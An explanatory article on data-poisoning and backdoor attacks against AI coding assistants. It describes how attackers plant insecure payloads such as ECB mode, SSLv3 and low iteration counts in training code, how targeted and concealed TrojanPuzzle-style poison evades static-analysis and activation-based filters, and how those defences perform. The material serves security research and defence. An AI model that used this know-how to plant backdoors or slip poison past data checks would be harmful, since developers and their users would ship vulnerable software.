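# Threat models for poisoning attacks on AI coding assistants

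## How coding assistants learn from public code, and what a threat model specifies

An AI coding assistant suggests code to a software developer inside the editor. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggests the rest of a line or a whole function as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. The suggestions come from a language model. Such models learn programming largely from public repositories, which are project folders that anyone can publish on sites such as GitHub.

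In a data poisoning attack, an attacker publishes code designed to change what a future model will suggest, and waits for a company to collect it as training data. If the attack works, the assistant later suggests something harmful to a developer, who keeps it. How dangerous this is depends on several assumptions about the attacker and everyone else involved. Security researchers write these assumptions down in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the victim does.

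### From public code to a suggestion

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes next-token prediction as the most fundamental training task. The model predicts the next token of a real file, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) so that the true token becomes more probable. For a file with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

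$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

added up over every file in the corpus. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula concerns security. If most files that deal with some task choose a certain option, the loss falls when the model favours that option, and it makes no difference whether careful engineers wrote those files or an attacker did.

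Developers mostly edit in the middle of a file, with code both above and below the cursor. Many recent models therefore also train on a fill-in-the-middle task, in which the trainer cuts a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, puts the middle last, and has the model predict it from the other two parts.

Companies rarely publish their whole training process, but JetBrains, which makes code editors, has done so. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a completion model that serves hundreds of thousands of developers. The team combined existing code collections, such as The Stack, with newly gathered open-source code, and sampled the mixture repeatedly until it had about 4 trillion tokens. It kept only files with permissive licences and removed personal information. Neither step involves checking for insecure code. Pre-training on this mixture, with half of the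 files in fill-in-the-middle form, took about 14 days on 256 processors. The team then fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained the model further for a narrower job. Fine-tuning used the same raw data, but added context from other files in the project and replaced the random gaps of pre-training with more realistic ones, such as a whole loop body. Finally, the team used feedback from real use to suppress unhelpful suggestions.

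GitHub trains Copilot's completion model in a similar way. According to its *The road to better completions*, the company further trains a generally pre-trained model on code from nearly 10 million public and internal repositories, then applies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). Other training stages are much harder for an outsider to reach. For example, GitHub fine-tuned a separate model, which predicts a developer's next edit, on recorded editing sessions of internal volunteers. A threat model for data poisoning therefore has to name the training stage that the attacker's files enter. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial assistants because, as Pavlichenko and colleagues note, vendors deliver them as closed services with undisclosed or restricted models.

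After training, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt varies. The prompt is the code around the cursor, often with excerpts from other files in the same project. *CARET* (2026), a paper on code completion across a whole repository, writes this as $\hat{y} \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid C \oplus X_l)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ produces a suggestion $\hat{y}$ given the code before the cursor, $X_l$, joined to retrieved context $C$. Every project uses the same weights, so anything harmful the model has learned carries over to all of them.

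### The example of ECB encryption

Suppose a developer wants to encrypt some records with AES, a standard cipher. AES encrypts only one block of 16 bytes at a time, so the developer must also choose a mode, which is a rule for handling messages longer than one block. The simplest is Electronic Codebook, or ECB. It splits the message into blocks $M_1, M_2, \dots$ and encrypts each separately with the same key $K$:

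$$C_i = E_K(M_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_i = M_j \iff C_i = C_j.$$

According to NIST, the US standards institute, Electronic Codebook (ECB) mode encrypts blocks independently and without randomisation, so anyone who compares two ciphertext blocks can tell whether the original blocks matched. If a staff database stores each salary in its own block, a thief without the key can't read the salaries but can see which employees earn the same. A thief who learns one employee's salary then knows the salary of everyone else who earns that amount. Cipher Block Chaining (CBC) avoids this by mixing each block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, starting from a random value. NIST has decided to limit its approval of ECB to uses that its other standards or guidance specifically allow.

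ECB makes a good test case because it looks harmless. The program runs, the data decrypts correctly, and the code can differ from a safe version by only one short name. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, built their first attack around ECB and got two autocompleters of the time to recommend it. They add that programmers already make this mistake on their own, so they are likely to accept a confident suggestion to use it.

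The *payload* is the harmful code that the attacker wants the assistant to suggest, which in this example is the name of ECB mode. Schuster and colleagues call the payload the bait. The *trigger* is the feature of the developer's code or request that makes a poisoned model suggest the payload, here the place where a program selects an encryption mode. A *backdoor* is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the trigger is present. *Data poisoning* means changing a model's behaviour by adding crafted examples to its training data, with no other access to training. *Model poisoning* means changing the weights directly, for instance by fine-tuning a copy of the model and distributing it, and requires a much stronger position in the supply chain.

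Terminology varies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses "backdoor attack" only when the attacker adds a specific trigger to prompts, and "poisoning attack" when the poison has no explicit trigger. The ECB attack doesn't fit clearly into either category because its trigger is ordinary encryption code, but it does install a backdoor in the broader sense defined above.

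### Goal, access, knowledge, and the victim's behaviour

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of system, and the stage at which the attack happens. A threat model for poisoned code suggestions should also cover how people other than the attacker behave, because the poison does no damage until they act on it.

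Schuster and colleagues define the attacker's goal as raising the probability that the model suggests the payload in the trigger context. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) defines it as getting the victim to release software containing the payload. An attack can succeed by the first definition and fail by the second, because a developer may reject the payload even if the model suggests it every time. The goal also includes whom the attacker wants to affect, which can be everyone who encounters the trigger (an untargeted attack) or only a chosen repository, company or developer (a targeted attack).

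**Access.** A data poisoner can write only some of the training files. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can do this without special privileges, by publishing repositories, submitting changes to popular projects or posting snippets on developer forums. The attacker in that paper never sees the victim's private data, training infrastructure or weights. The amount of poison an attacker can plant is called the *poisoning budget*.

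Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and training settings, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Papers on code models use these labels more loosely. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), the attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's model to help choose the poison. In the paper's black-box setting, the surrogate differs from the victim's model in one respect: architecture, training configuration, or training data. Vassilev and colleagues would call that gray-box. Two "black-box" results may therefore assume very different levels of attacker knowledge.

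A threat model specifies how two victims behave. The company that trains the model may use whatever it downloads or filter it first, and the developer may read each suggestion closely or accept it with little checking. Aghakhani and colleagues assume a developer who trusts suggestions "with little vetting". They support this with a user study in which people with access to a code-suggestion model produced more security vulnerabilities than people without it. This support is indirect, because an overall increase in vulnerabilities does not show how often a developer would accept one particular payload.

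### The objective in symbols

The attacker's problem at the level of the model has a compact form. Choose a set of poison files $P$ to solve

$$\max_{P:\,|P|\le m}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,p_{\theta(D\cup P)}(b\mid x)\,\big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{N}}\big[\ell(\theta(D\cup P);x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{N}}\big[\ell(\theta(D);x,y)\big]+\varepsilon .$$

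- $D$ is the training data the company would have had anyway, and $D\cup P$ is the same data with the poison mixed in.
- $m$ is the poisoning budget as a number of files. Some papers fix a share $\rho$ of the training set instead, so that $m=\lfloor \rho n\rfloor$ for a set of $n$ examples. With a million examples, $\rho = 1\%$ allows 10,000 poisoned ones.
- $\theta(D\cup P)$ stands for the weights that come out of training on that data. The attacker influences them only through $P$.
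- $b$ is the payload, and $p_\theta(b\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with $b$. For a payload of several tokens it is the product of their successive probabilities.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of prompts that contain the trigger: all the different programs in which somebody is about to pick an encryption mode. The average over $\mathcal{T}$ matters because the attacker has not seen the victim's program.
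- $\mathcal{N}$ is the range of all other prompts $x$, each with its correct continuation $y$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the small loss of quality that the attacker can afford.

The first line requires the payload in trigger contexts, and the second requires normal behaviour everywhere else. Ye and colleagues use nearly the same definition but replace the maximum with a threshold, so the model must produce the attacker's output on triggered inputs with probability at least $\tau$, for example 0.9. They also add a third condition, that neither people nor automated tools can easily tell the poisoned examples from clean ones. This restricts which files can go into $P$, and how strict the condition must be depends on how carefully the company inspects its data.

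"Normal" in the second line means as good as the clean model, not necessarily secure. A clean model may already suggest ECB sometimes, so the attacker's contribution is the difference $p_{\theta(D\cup P)}(b\mid x)-p_{\theta(D)}(b\mid x)$, and measuring it requires an unpoisoned baseline. The reported success rate also depends on how many suggestions are sampled per prompt. Many studies report attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of $k$ sampled suggestions contains the payload. If each suggestion contains the payload independently with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one hit is 5% for one suggestion and $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ for ten.

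An attacker needs the poisoned assistant to keep working well on everyone else's code, mostly because a model that got worse in general would fail pre-release checks and never reach the victim. GitHub runs its candidate completion models through automated coding tests, trials by its own developers and live comparisons with users, and ships a model only when the improvement holds up. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that ordinary performance metrics usually expose attacks that degrade a whole model. A backdoor largely escapes such metrics. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who wants high success with the trigger and unchanged behaviour without it, and notes that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason. For example, a benchmark with no encryption tasks cannot detect the ECB backdoor.

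The objective leaves out the people. For a payload to end up in released software, the company has to collect the poison and the developer has to keep the suggestion:

$$\Pr(\text{released}) = \Pr(\text{collected})\times\Pr(\text{suggested}\mid\text{collected})\times\Pr(\text{kept}\mid\text{suggested}).$$

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 30%, the product is 6%. Aghakhani and colleagues measure the middle factor and assume that the first and third favour the attacker. That is a reasonable way to study a model, but the resulting success rate is not the probability that an attack harms anyone.

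### Other attacks on the same assistant

Two other kinds of attack can make an assistant produce harmful code, but they differ from data poisoning in when the attacker acts and what the attacker can change. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that an otherwise working model gets it wrong. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that the model reads while answering. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from a third party, such as the author of a web page or of outside code that the assistant retrieves while answering.

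| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker can touch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Some of the training files |
| Adversarial example | After deployment | The input to the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | After deployment | Material the assistant reads while answering |

A data poisoner acts before the model is trained, so she has fewer triggers to choose from than an attacker who can also edit the model's input. An attacker with that access can use any trigger, however odd, and insert it when she wants the attack to run. In their chapter on predictive models such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as requiring control of both training and test data. The attacker plants a pattern in the training images and later adds it to the image she wants the model to misclassify. The attacker that Schuster and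 colleagues describe cannot edit the developer's file, so she needs a trigger that developers will type on their own, at a point where they make a decision about security.

Once a model has been trained on poisoned code, the attacker needs no access to the developer's machine and has nothing more to do. One poisoned model can affect every project that uses it. Deleting the planted repository after training does not remove the poison, because the model's weights stay the same. By contrast, taking down a web page ends a prompt injection that depended on it, at least for assistants that fetch the page afresh.

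## Insecure encryption suggestions in two autocompleters, 2021

Schuster and colleagues presented the ECB attack at USENIX Security in 2021, as part of the first full threat model for poisoned code suggestions. Other researchers were poisoning models of code at about the same time, but their attackers also supplied the code that the model later examined. For example, a malware author might want a classifier to pass her program as harmless. She could more easily alter her own file until an unpoisoned model misclassified it. The attacker in Schuster and colleagues' threat model wants to change the suggestions that other people see, and she has to poison the model because she can't edit their files.

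### The two autocompleters

Autocompleters of that period did much less than Copilot. When a developer typed a dot after a module's name, the editor found the valid completions, and the model put the most likely ones at the top of a short list. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe one such system, Pythia, which Microsoft shipped in IntelliCode, an extension for its editor VS Code. They trained it on 2,700 of the most-starred Python repositories on GitHub. Pythia is a recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them. Its input is a program's syntax tree, which omits comments.

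A competing product, Deep TabNine, used GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads raw text, including comments. According to the technology news site Synced (2019), Deep TabNine was trained on about two million files from GitHub.

Schuster and colleagues trained their own versions of both autocompleters. From a 2020 archive of GitHub, they took the 3,400 most-starred Python repositories that passed basic filtering. They used 2,800 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Each model took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card. The GPT-2 model's top five suggestions included the developer's actual choice 92.7% of the time, and the Pythia model's did so 88.5% of the time.

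Microsoft's original Pythia scored 92%. Schuster and colleagues attributed the gap to Microsoft's better static analysis, the part of the editor that works out what may follow the dot. But their Pythia was also much smaller, with 8 hidden units in each of its two recurrent layers, compared with the 100 that Svyatkovskiy and colleagues had settled on. Their version is therefore a doubtful stand-in for the product, which matters because the two autocompleters reacted very differently to the same attack.

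### What makes a good payload

The attacker may choose any payload that looks plausible where it appears and could introduce a major vulnerability if a developer accepts it. The need for plausibility rules out most harmful code. For example, few developers would keep a line that emails the user's passwords to a stranger. Schuster and colleagues chose three payloads, including ECB mode, that are insecure options for decisions the developer has to make anyway.

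Another is SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. Someone who can intercept an SSLv3 connection can steal login details from it. A Python program sets the protocol version with a constant, and the most common choice in public code is `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`. Despite its name, this constant excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3 and selects the newer TLS protocol. The harmful constant, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, is one character shorter. It was also the default in parts of Python's own library until 2016 and still appears in a lot of old code, so a developer may well have seen it before without suspecting a problem.

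The remaining payload is a low iteration count in password-based encryption, where a program turns a password into a key by running it through a hash function many times. A thief with the encrypted file can guess passwords but has to repeat the calculation for each guess. Trying $N$ passwords therefore takes $N \times c$ hash runs, where $c$ is the number of iterations. At $c = 1000$, the minimum that the researchers take from NIST guidance of 2010, a million guesses take a billion runs, compared with a million runs at $c = 1$. The program behaves the same way in both cases, and a developer unfamiliar with this parameter has little reason to object to a small number.

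Results from the unpoisoned models give some support to the claim that these payloads are plausible. Before any attack, GPT-2 listed ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, with an average confidence of 7.8%, and SSLv3 in 91.2% of them, with an average confidence of 21.4%. The attacker only has to move an existing suggestion to the top. Because ECB was already in GPT-2's top five, its presence there after the attack is weak evidence that the attack worked. Real projects also contain such mistakes. A reviewer of the paper noticed that two of its three case-study programs already misused encryption in other ways.

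None of this measures what developers do when the suggestion appears. In their conference talk, Schuster and colleagues asked "Will they take the bait?" and answered by citing studies in which developers copied insecure code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

### Two kinds of access

Schuster and colleagues considered two attackers with the same goal, a data poisoner and a model poisoner. The data poisoner can use her own repository, though she might first have to inflate its star rating to get it selected for the training data. The model poisoner works inside the supply chain, where she may run the server on which a company trains its model or control the plugin that delivers the model to developers.

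The researchers concede that an attacker with that much access to a closed-source plugin could put malicious code straight into it instead of tampering with the language model. In an open-source plugin, however, every line of code traces back to a named developer and goes through review, so colleagues would probably catch a malicious one. The model's weights, by contrast, are a large file of numbers that changes with each round of training, and developers typically don't track its history.

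A model poisoner also controls the training objective. In the experiments, she fine-tuned a finished model on the poison files, updating the weights based only on its predictions at the point of the security choice. A data poisoner lacks this control, so the model has to learn the payload from her files while it learns from the rest of the corpus.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs a large collection of popular code from which to make the poison. According to Schuster and colleagues, she does not need to know the exact architecture of the victim's model, only a few coarse facts that she can discover by using the product. One such fact is whether the model uses comments, because if it ignores them, the attack can't target a company by the copyright notice at the top of its files. The researchers tested Deep TabNine by hand and found that it does use comments.

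An attacker would also want to know what kinds of code the model completes. Pythia suggests only attributes, the names that follow a dot, such as the name of an encryption mode. It never suggests numbers, so an attacker cannot poison it to suggest an iteration count.

### The untargeted attack

To imitate a real autocompleter, the researchers used static analysis to list the completions $A$ that were possible at the cursor. They then rescaled the model's probabilities so that they added up to one over that list:

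$$\tilde p_\theta(a\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a'\in A}p_\theta(a'\mid x)}.$$

This rescaled value is the model's confidence in completion $a$. If the model assigns 2% to ECB, 0.5% to CBC and the remaining 97.5% to text that can't follow the dot, its confidence in ECB is 80%. A completion can therefore have high confidence but a low raw probability. The rescaled value determines the order of the list, and products typically showed it to the developer.

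Most attacks used 800 files containing the payload. Some added one or two more sets of 800, partly to keep the model's other suggestions intact, for a total of up to 2,400 files. For untargeted data poisoning, Schuster and colleagues put the poison for all the payloads into one corpus and trained a single model on it. They then took 1,500 files from repositories outside the training set, inserted a line with an encryption, protocol or iteration choice at a random place in each, and tested the model on them.

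| Model | Payload | Payload is the top suggestion (clean → poisoned) | Average confidence in the payload (clean → poisoned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% → 100.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| GPT-2 | Few iterations | 0.6% → 77.4% | 8.0% → 24.5% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 36.9% |

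On GPT-2 the attack worked for all three payloads, and for ECB it worked every time. The low iteration count became the top suggestion in 77.4% of cases, though the model's average confidence in it was only 24.5%. The model divides probability among all the numbers in its vocabulary, so about a quarter is usually enough for first place. The threat model defines the goal as raising the payload's probability, and by that measure the result for iterations is modest. A developer who tends to accept the top suggestion would still get the payload most of the time.

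The attack on ECB probably succeeded largely because few genuine examples competed with the planted ones. Only 2% of the training repositories, about 56 of 2,800, contained code that selects an AES mode. Training favours whatever most files do in a given situation, and the 800 planted files may well have outnumbered the genuine ones. This is a guess, since the researchers don't report how many genuine examples the corpus held, but it suggests that rare decisions are easier to poison than common ones.

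It can't be the whole explanation, because the ECB attack failed on Pythia, which learned from the same repositories. The poison raised ECB's presence in the top five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8% of cases, but ECB never came first. Even an untargeted model poisoner, who had direct access to the weights and could fine-tune Pythia on nothing but poison, got ECB to the top in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 92.7% for SSLv3. Schuster and colleagues report the difference without explaining it.

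Data poisoning did not reduce the models' general accuracy. The poisoned GPT-2 models listed the right answer in their top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model, and the poisoned Pythia models also matched their clean version. But the data-poisoned models were worse at completing other attributes of the same two Python modules. The share of correct top suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for the AES module and from 41% to 29% for the SSL module. A company that tested its model specifically on encryption code might notice a drop of that size.

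Model poisoning was generally stronger than data poisoning. On GPT-2, it made the payload the top suggestion in 100% of cases for ECB, 93.0% for SSLv3 and 100% for iterations. It also reduced general accuracy, usually by less than one percentage point. A model poisoner who has the original training data can avoid that loss by retraining from scratch with the poison mixed in. This amounts to data poisoning and gives up some of the extra strength.

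### Singling out a repository or a developer

An attacker who poisons everyone's suggestions risks being noticed, so Schuster and colleagues introduced the targeted attack, which was, as far as they knew, a new type of attack on machine learning.

Suppose we divide the trigger contexts into those in the target's files, $\mathcal{T}_t$, and those in everybody else's, $\mathcal{T}_o$. The targeted attacker wants to solve

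$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_t}\big[p_{\theta(D\cup P)}(b\mid x)\big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_o}\big[p_{\theta(D\cup P)}(b\mid x)\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_o}\big[p_{\theta(D)}(b\mid x)\big].$$

In words, the payload should become as likely as possible in the target's files and no more likely than before anywhere else.

The model receives only the text above the cursor, so that text must contain features that identify the target. It often does. Files from one company may share a copyright line, and files in one project tend to import the same module. In a project called Sugar Tensor, 92% of the files contain the same line with the author's email address. In 50% of the more than 200 test repositories, three such features were enough to cover over half of the files. That share rose to 60% if the features could include comments. The features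 almost never appeared in unrelated files. The targeted poison pairs insecure examples that contain the target's features with secure examples that don't, so the model learns to distinguish the two cases.

Model poisoning was very effective. One case study targeted basicRAT, a small research program for controlling a computer remotely. At the line where basicRAT chooses its encryption mode, the clean GPT-2 model assigned 91.7% confidence to CBC and 3.8% to ECB. After the attack, it assigned 100.0% to ECB. In files outside the target, average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, so the attack made the model slightly safer there. That comparison covers only four files, but a larger test with inserted triggers found a change in the same direction for GPT-2.

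Data poisoning was far less precise. The table shows how often the payload was the top suggestion after each kind of targeted attack.

| Model and payload | Data poisoning, target's files | Data poisoning, other files | Model poisoning, target's files | Model poisoning, other files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
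| GPT-2, few iterations | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 96.7% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 3.3% |

Poisoning aimed at a single repository still exposed many other developers to the insecure suggestions. When the attack made the GPT-2 autocompleter suggest ECB mode to its target, ECB also became the top suggestion in 22.0% of other developers' files, up from none with the clean model. In the attack on iteration counts, the model's average confidence in the insecure suggestion was almost as high elsewhere (36.8%) as in the target's files (39.8%). An attacker who targeted one repository to stay hidden would also have needed several times as much poisoned data as for an untargeted attack, with 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure files for each target.

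The difference in access probably explains this. A model poisoner's fine-tuning concentrates on the link between the target's features and the payload. In ordinary training, that link is one small pattern among millions, and GPT-2 seems to have learned the simpler pattern that ECB is common. Pythia's result for SSLv3 doesn't fit this explanation, since data poisoning did better than model poisoning in the target's files. But each data-poisoning figure is based on only three target repositories, so any single row is weak evidence.

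The choice of targets also favoured the attacker. The researchers picked repositories in which at most three features covered at least 75% of the files, and they measured success only in files that contained a feature. They also took the features from the same files they tested the attack on. A real attacker works from an older version of the project and has to assume that future files will look similar, which is reasonable for import lines and copyright notices.

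### How far the assumptions hold

The attacker in these experiments built her poison files from the same 2,800 repositories that the victim used for training. Schuster and colleagues did this for convenience and say that the two collections need not be the same. The overlap still gave her an advantage, because the poison files were altered copies of code the model was also trained on. Such overlap was perhaps fairly realistic in 2021, since both sides could download the most-starred Python projects and get much the same list. It is less realistic for a company that also trains on private code. The study did not test a separate attacker corpus, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

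The researchers also added the poisoned files to the training corpus themselves, so the files were certain to be included. A real data poisoner has to get at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines of code in total, into repositories that the company selects. Only 1.5% of repositories are that large. The files have to parse, but the code in them does not have to work. If it doesn't, people who try to use it will find out, which is a problem for an attacker whose repository is supposed to look popular.

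The claim about architecture has the weakest evidence of any part of the threat model. The researchers attacked two very different models with the same general method, which supports the claim. But they adjusted the poison to each model, keeping comments out of the targeting features for Pythia and changing the size and make-up of the targeted poison for GPT-2. They never tested poison built for one model on the other. The ECB attack succeeded in 100% of cases on one architecture and 0% on the other. An attacker who didn't know which of the two her victim used could still have carried out the attack, but could not have predicted whether it would work.

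### Defences

Schuster and colleagues tested two ways of finding poison in the training data. Both analyse a model's internal activations as it processes each file, on the theory that poisoned files leave a recognisable pattern. *Activation clustering* sorts the files into two groups and treats one group as poisoned. *Spectral signatures* gives each file an outlier score and removes those with high scores. The researchers gave the defender examples of the attacker's own poison, which a real company would not have.

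Even so, activation clustering wrongly flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of clean files, depending on the model and the attack. In the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, it flagged 86.0% of the poisoned files and 81.0% of the clean ones, hardly better than deleting files at random. Spectral signatures had false-positive rates from 17.8% to 89.8%. The method's best result came against the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, where it found all of the poisoned files and discarded 17.8% of the clean ones. A company with data to spare might accept that loss, but it could not know in advance which attack it faced.

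A third defence, *fine-pruning*, repairs the model rather than the data. The defender removes the parts of the network that are mostly inactive, then fine-tunes the rest on a small set of trusted code. On the data-poisoned GPT-2, this cut ECB from 100% of top suggestions to 0% and SSLv3 from 90.5% to 0.1%. It also lowered top-five accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on GPT-2 and by about 7 on Pythia. The researchers consider this loss too large for a product and call existing defences "largely ineffective". That seems harsh for GPT-2, where fine-pruning stopped the payload and the only objection is the lost accuracy. Finding trusted code is a harder problem, because a company that trains on public repositories does so for lack of a comparable supply of its own.

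Simpler checks may do better in particular cases. A defender who knows which payload to look for can search the training files for it. A company that fears a targeted attack can search them for files that imitate its own. The researchers expect this to work, but it protects only companies that think to do it. They note that an attacker could vary the poisoned files to get past some of the obvious filters.

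### What became of the two models

Both models are now obsolete. Microsoft deprecated its IntelliCode extensions for VS Code on 12 November 2025 and recommends Copilot instead, according to Real Python's *Visual Studio IntelliCode*. By then the main extension had over 60 million downloads, according to the German technology site heise online. Pythia ranked the names that could follow a dot, while the assistants that replaced it write whole functions.

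Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the attack in 2023 on larger models that write longer passages of code, using payloads of several tokens. With 0.2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a model with 350 million parameters included the payload in at least one of ten suggestions for 41.88% of the test prompts. Comparing this figure with the 100% for ECB doesn't show whether the newer model was safer, because the newer payloads are longer and harder to reproduce, while allowing ten attempts per prompt is more lenient than requiring first place in a list.

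## Whole insecure code fragments and a victim who filters the data: TrojanPuzzle

The poison files of 2021 contained the payload as ordinary code, so a company that scanned its training data for known security mistakes could have found and deleted them. In 2023, Aghakhani and colleagues, a team largely from Microsoft, asked whether poisoning still works against a company that runs such a scan. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Their payloads were whole fragments of insecure code.

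### An attacker who wants the code released

The attacker in this threat model wants the victim to release software that contains the payload, but the experiments test only whether the poisoned model suggests it. Whether the suggestion ends up in released software depends on the assumption that developers do little vetting, which only studies of real developers can check.

TrojanPuzzle also assumes that the company building the assistant fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a large collection of code from public sources such as GitHub. The attacker controls some of the files in that collection but no other part of the training. She does not need to know the model's architecture.

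Poisoning the fine-tuning data helps the attacker because her files make up a larger share of it than they would of the pre-training data, and because no further training follows in the experiments. Copilot's completion model does get further training, and the study does not test whether a backdoor would survive it.

The evidence on architecture is limited, as it was in 2021, because both models in the study belong to one family and tokenize text the same way. In one trial, the researchers took this tokenization into account when they designed the poison, so their attacker knew at least something about the model.

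### Scanning the training data

A static analyser looks for known mistakes in code without running it. This defence can work very well against the plain attack of 2021, which Aghakhani and colleagues call SIMPLE. In one of their trials, an existing rule from Semgrep, a popular analyser, found every SIMPLE poison file. They then developed two variants, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, whose poison is harder for analysers to find.

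The Semgrep test made the filter look more effective than it would be in practice, because the rule matched the exact payload. A company doesn't know the payload in advance and has to scan for every kind of insecure code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested a broad set of Semgrep's security rules on training data that paired written task descriptions with code. The poison replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Semgrep missed some of the poison and flagged some clean examples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which had done badly in 2021, also failed to separate poison from clean data. The models were small and old by current standards, and the extended dataset held only 1,610 pairs, so the result is suggestive at most. Still, even unconcealed poison might get past a real filter.

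Some companies may not scan for insecure code at all. JetBrains's published account of preparing Mellum's training data mentions no such check. Against a company that doesn't scan, an attacker would have no reason to choose COVERT or TrojanPuzzle over SIMPLE, which was also slightly more effective than either. A victim who filters the data is therefore more careful than the public record shows companies to be, and the results for COVERT and TrojanPuzzle matter most if companies start to filter seriously.

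### A payload with a missing part

TrojanPuzzle is the strictest variant. One part of the payload never appears in the poison, so the attack relies on the developer's own code containing that part for the model to copy.

The researchers tested four weaknesses from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. In the cross-site scripting trial, for example, a developer is about to fill in a page template in Flask, a Python web framework. Flask's own function for this neutralises any code a visitor typed into a form, but the payload fills in the template another way, which skips this protection.

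For each weakness, Aghakhani and colleagues searched real projects for files where a programmer had to make the relevant choice, then counted how many of those files already contained the missing part.

| Weakness | What it can allow | Relevant files | Files with the missing part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Running a script in another user's browser | 1,345 | 98.07% |
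| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Reading files outside the intended folder | 88 | 87.5% |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | Running commands through a crafted data file | 862 | 91.88% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Changing what a database query does | 249 | 37.35% |

If a fraction $s$ of the relevant files contains the missing part, and the attack works on a fraction $q$ of those, it works on a fraction $sq$ of the relevant files. The factor $s$ hardly matters for cross-site scripting, but for SQL injection even an attack with $q=1$ would fail on more than three fifths of the relevant files.

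The conference's reviewers raised the same concern, noting that TrojanPuzzle does not work for arbitrary weaknesses. They asked for an example with improper input validation, which the researchers couldn't provide. Aghakhani and colleagues agreed that the method is not universal, but said the example was missing because they had found no real code in which that weakness could arise and did not want to test on invented code.

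### The experiment

The researchers collected 614,901 Python files from 18,310 public repositories and divided the repositories into three parts. They made the poison from the first part, drew the victim's clean training files from the second, and used the third to measure general performance. This corrects a weakness of the 2021 study, in which attacker and victim worked from the same repositories. The test prompts came from the attacker's part, but from files she had not used for poison.

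The victim's models were two versions of CodeGen, an open model family from Salesforce, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, fine-tuning ran for up to three epochs (passes over the data) on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poison.

For each weakness, the researchers set aside 40 relevant files, cut each one off just before the secure line, and asked the model to continue. They drew 50 suggestions per prompt at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). They calculated attack@k from the first $k$ suggestions at each temperature and kept the highest of the three results. A suggestion counted only if it contained the attacker's exact mistake, so one with a different SQL injection flaw, for example, did not count.

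| Attack | 350M model, attack@10 | 350M model, attack@50 | 2.7B model, attack@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% |

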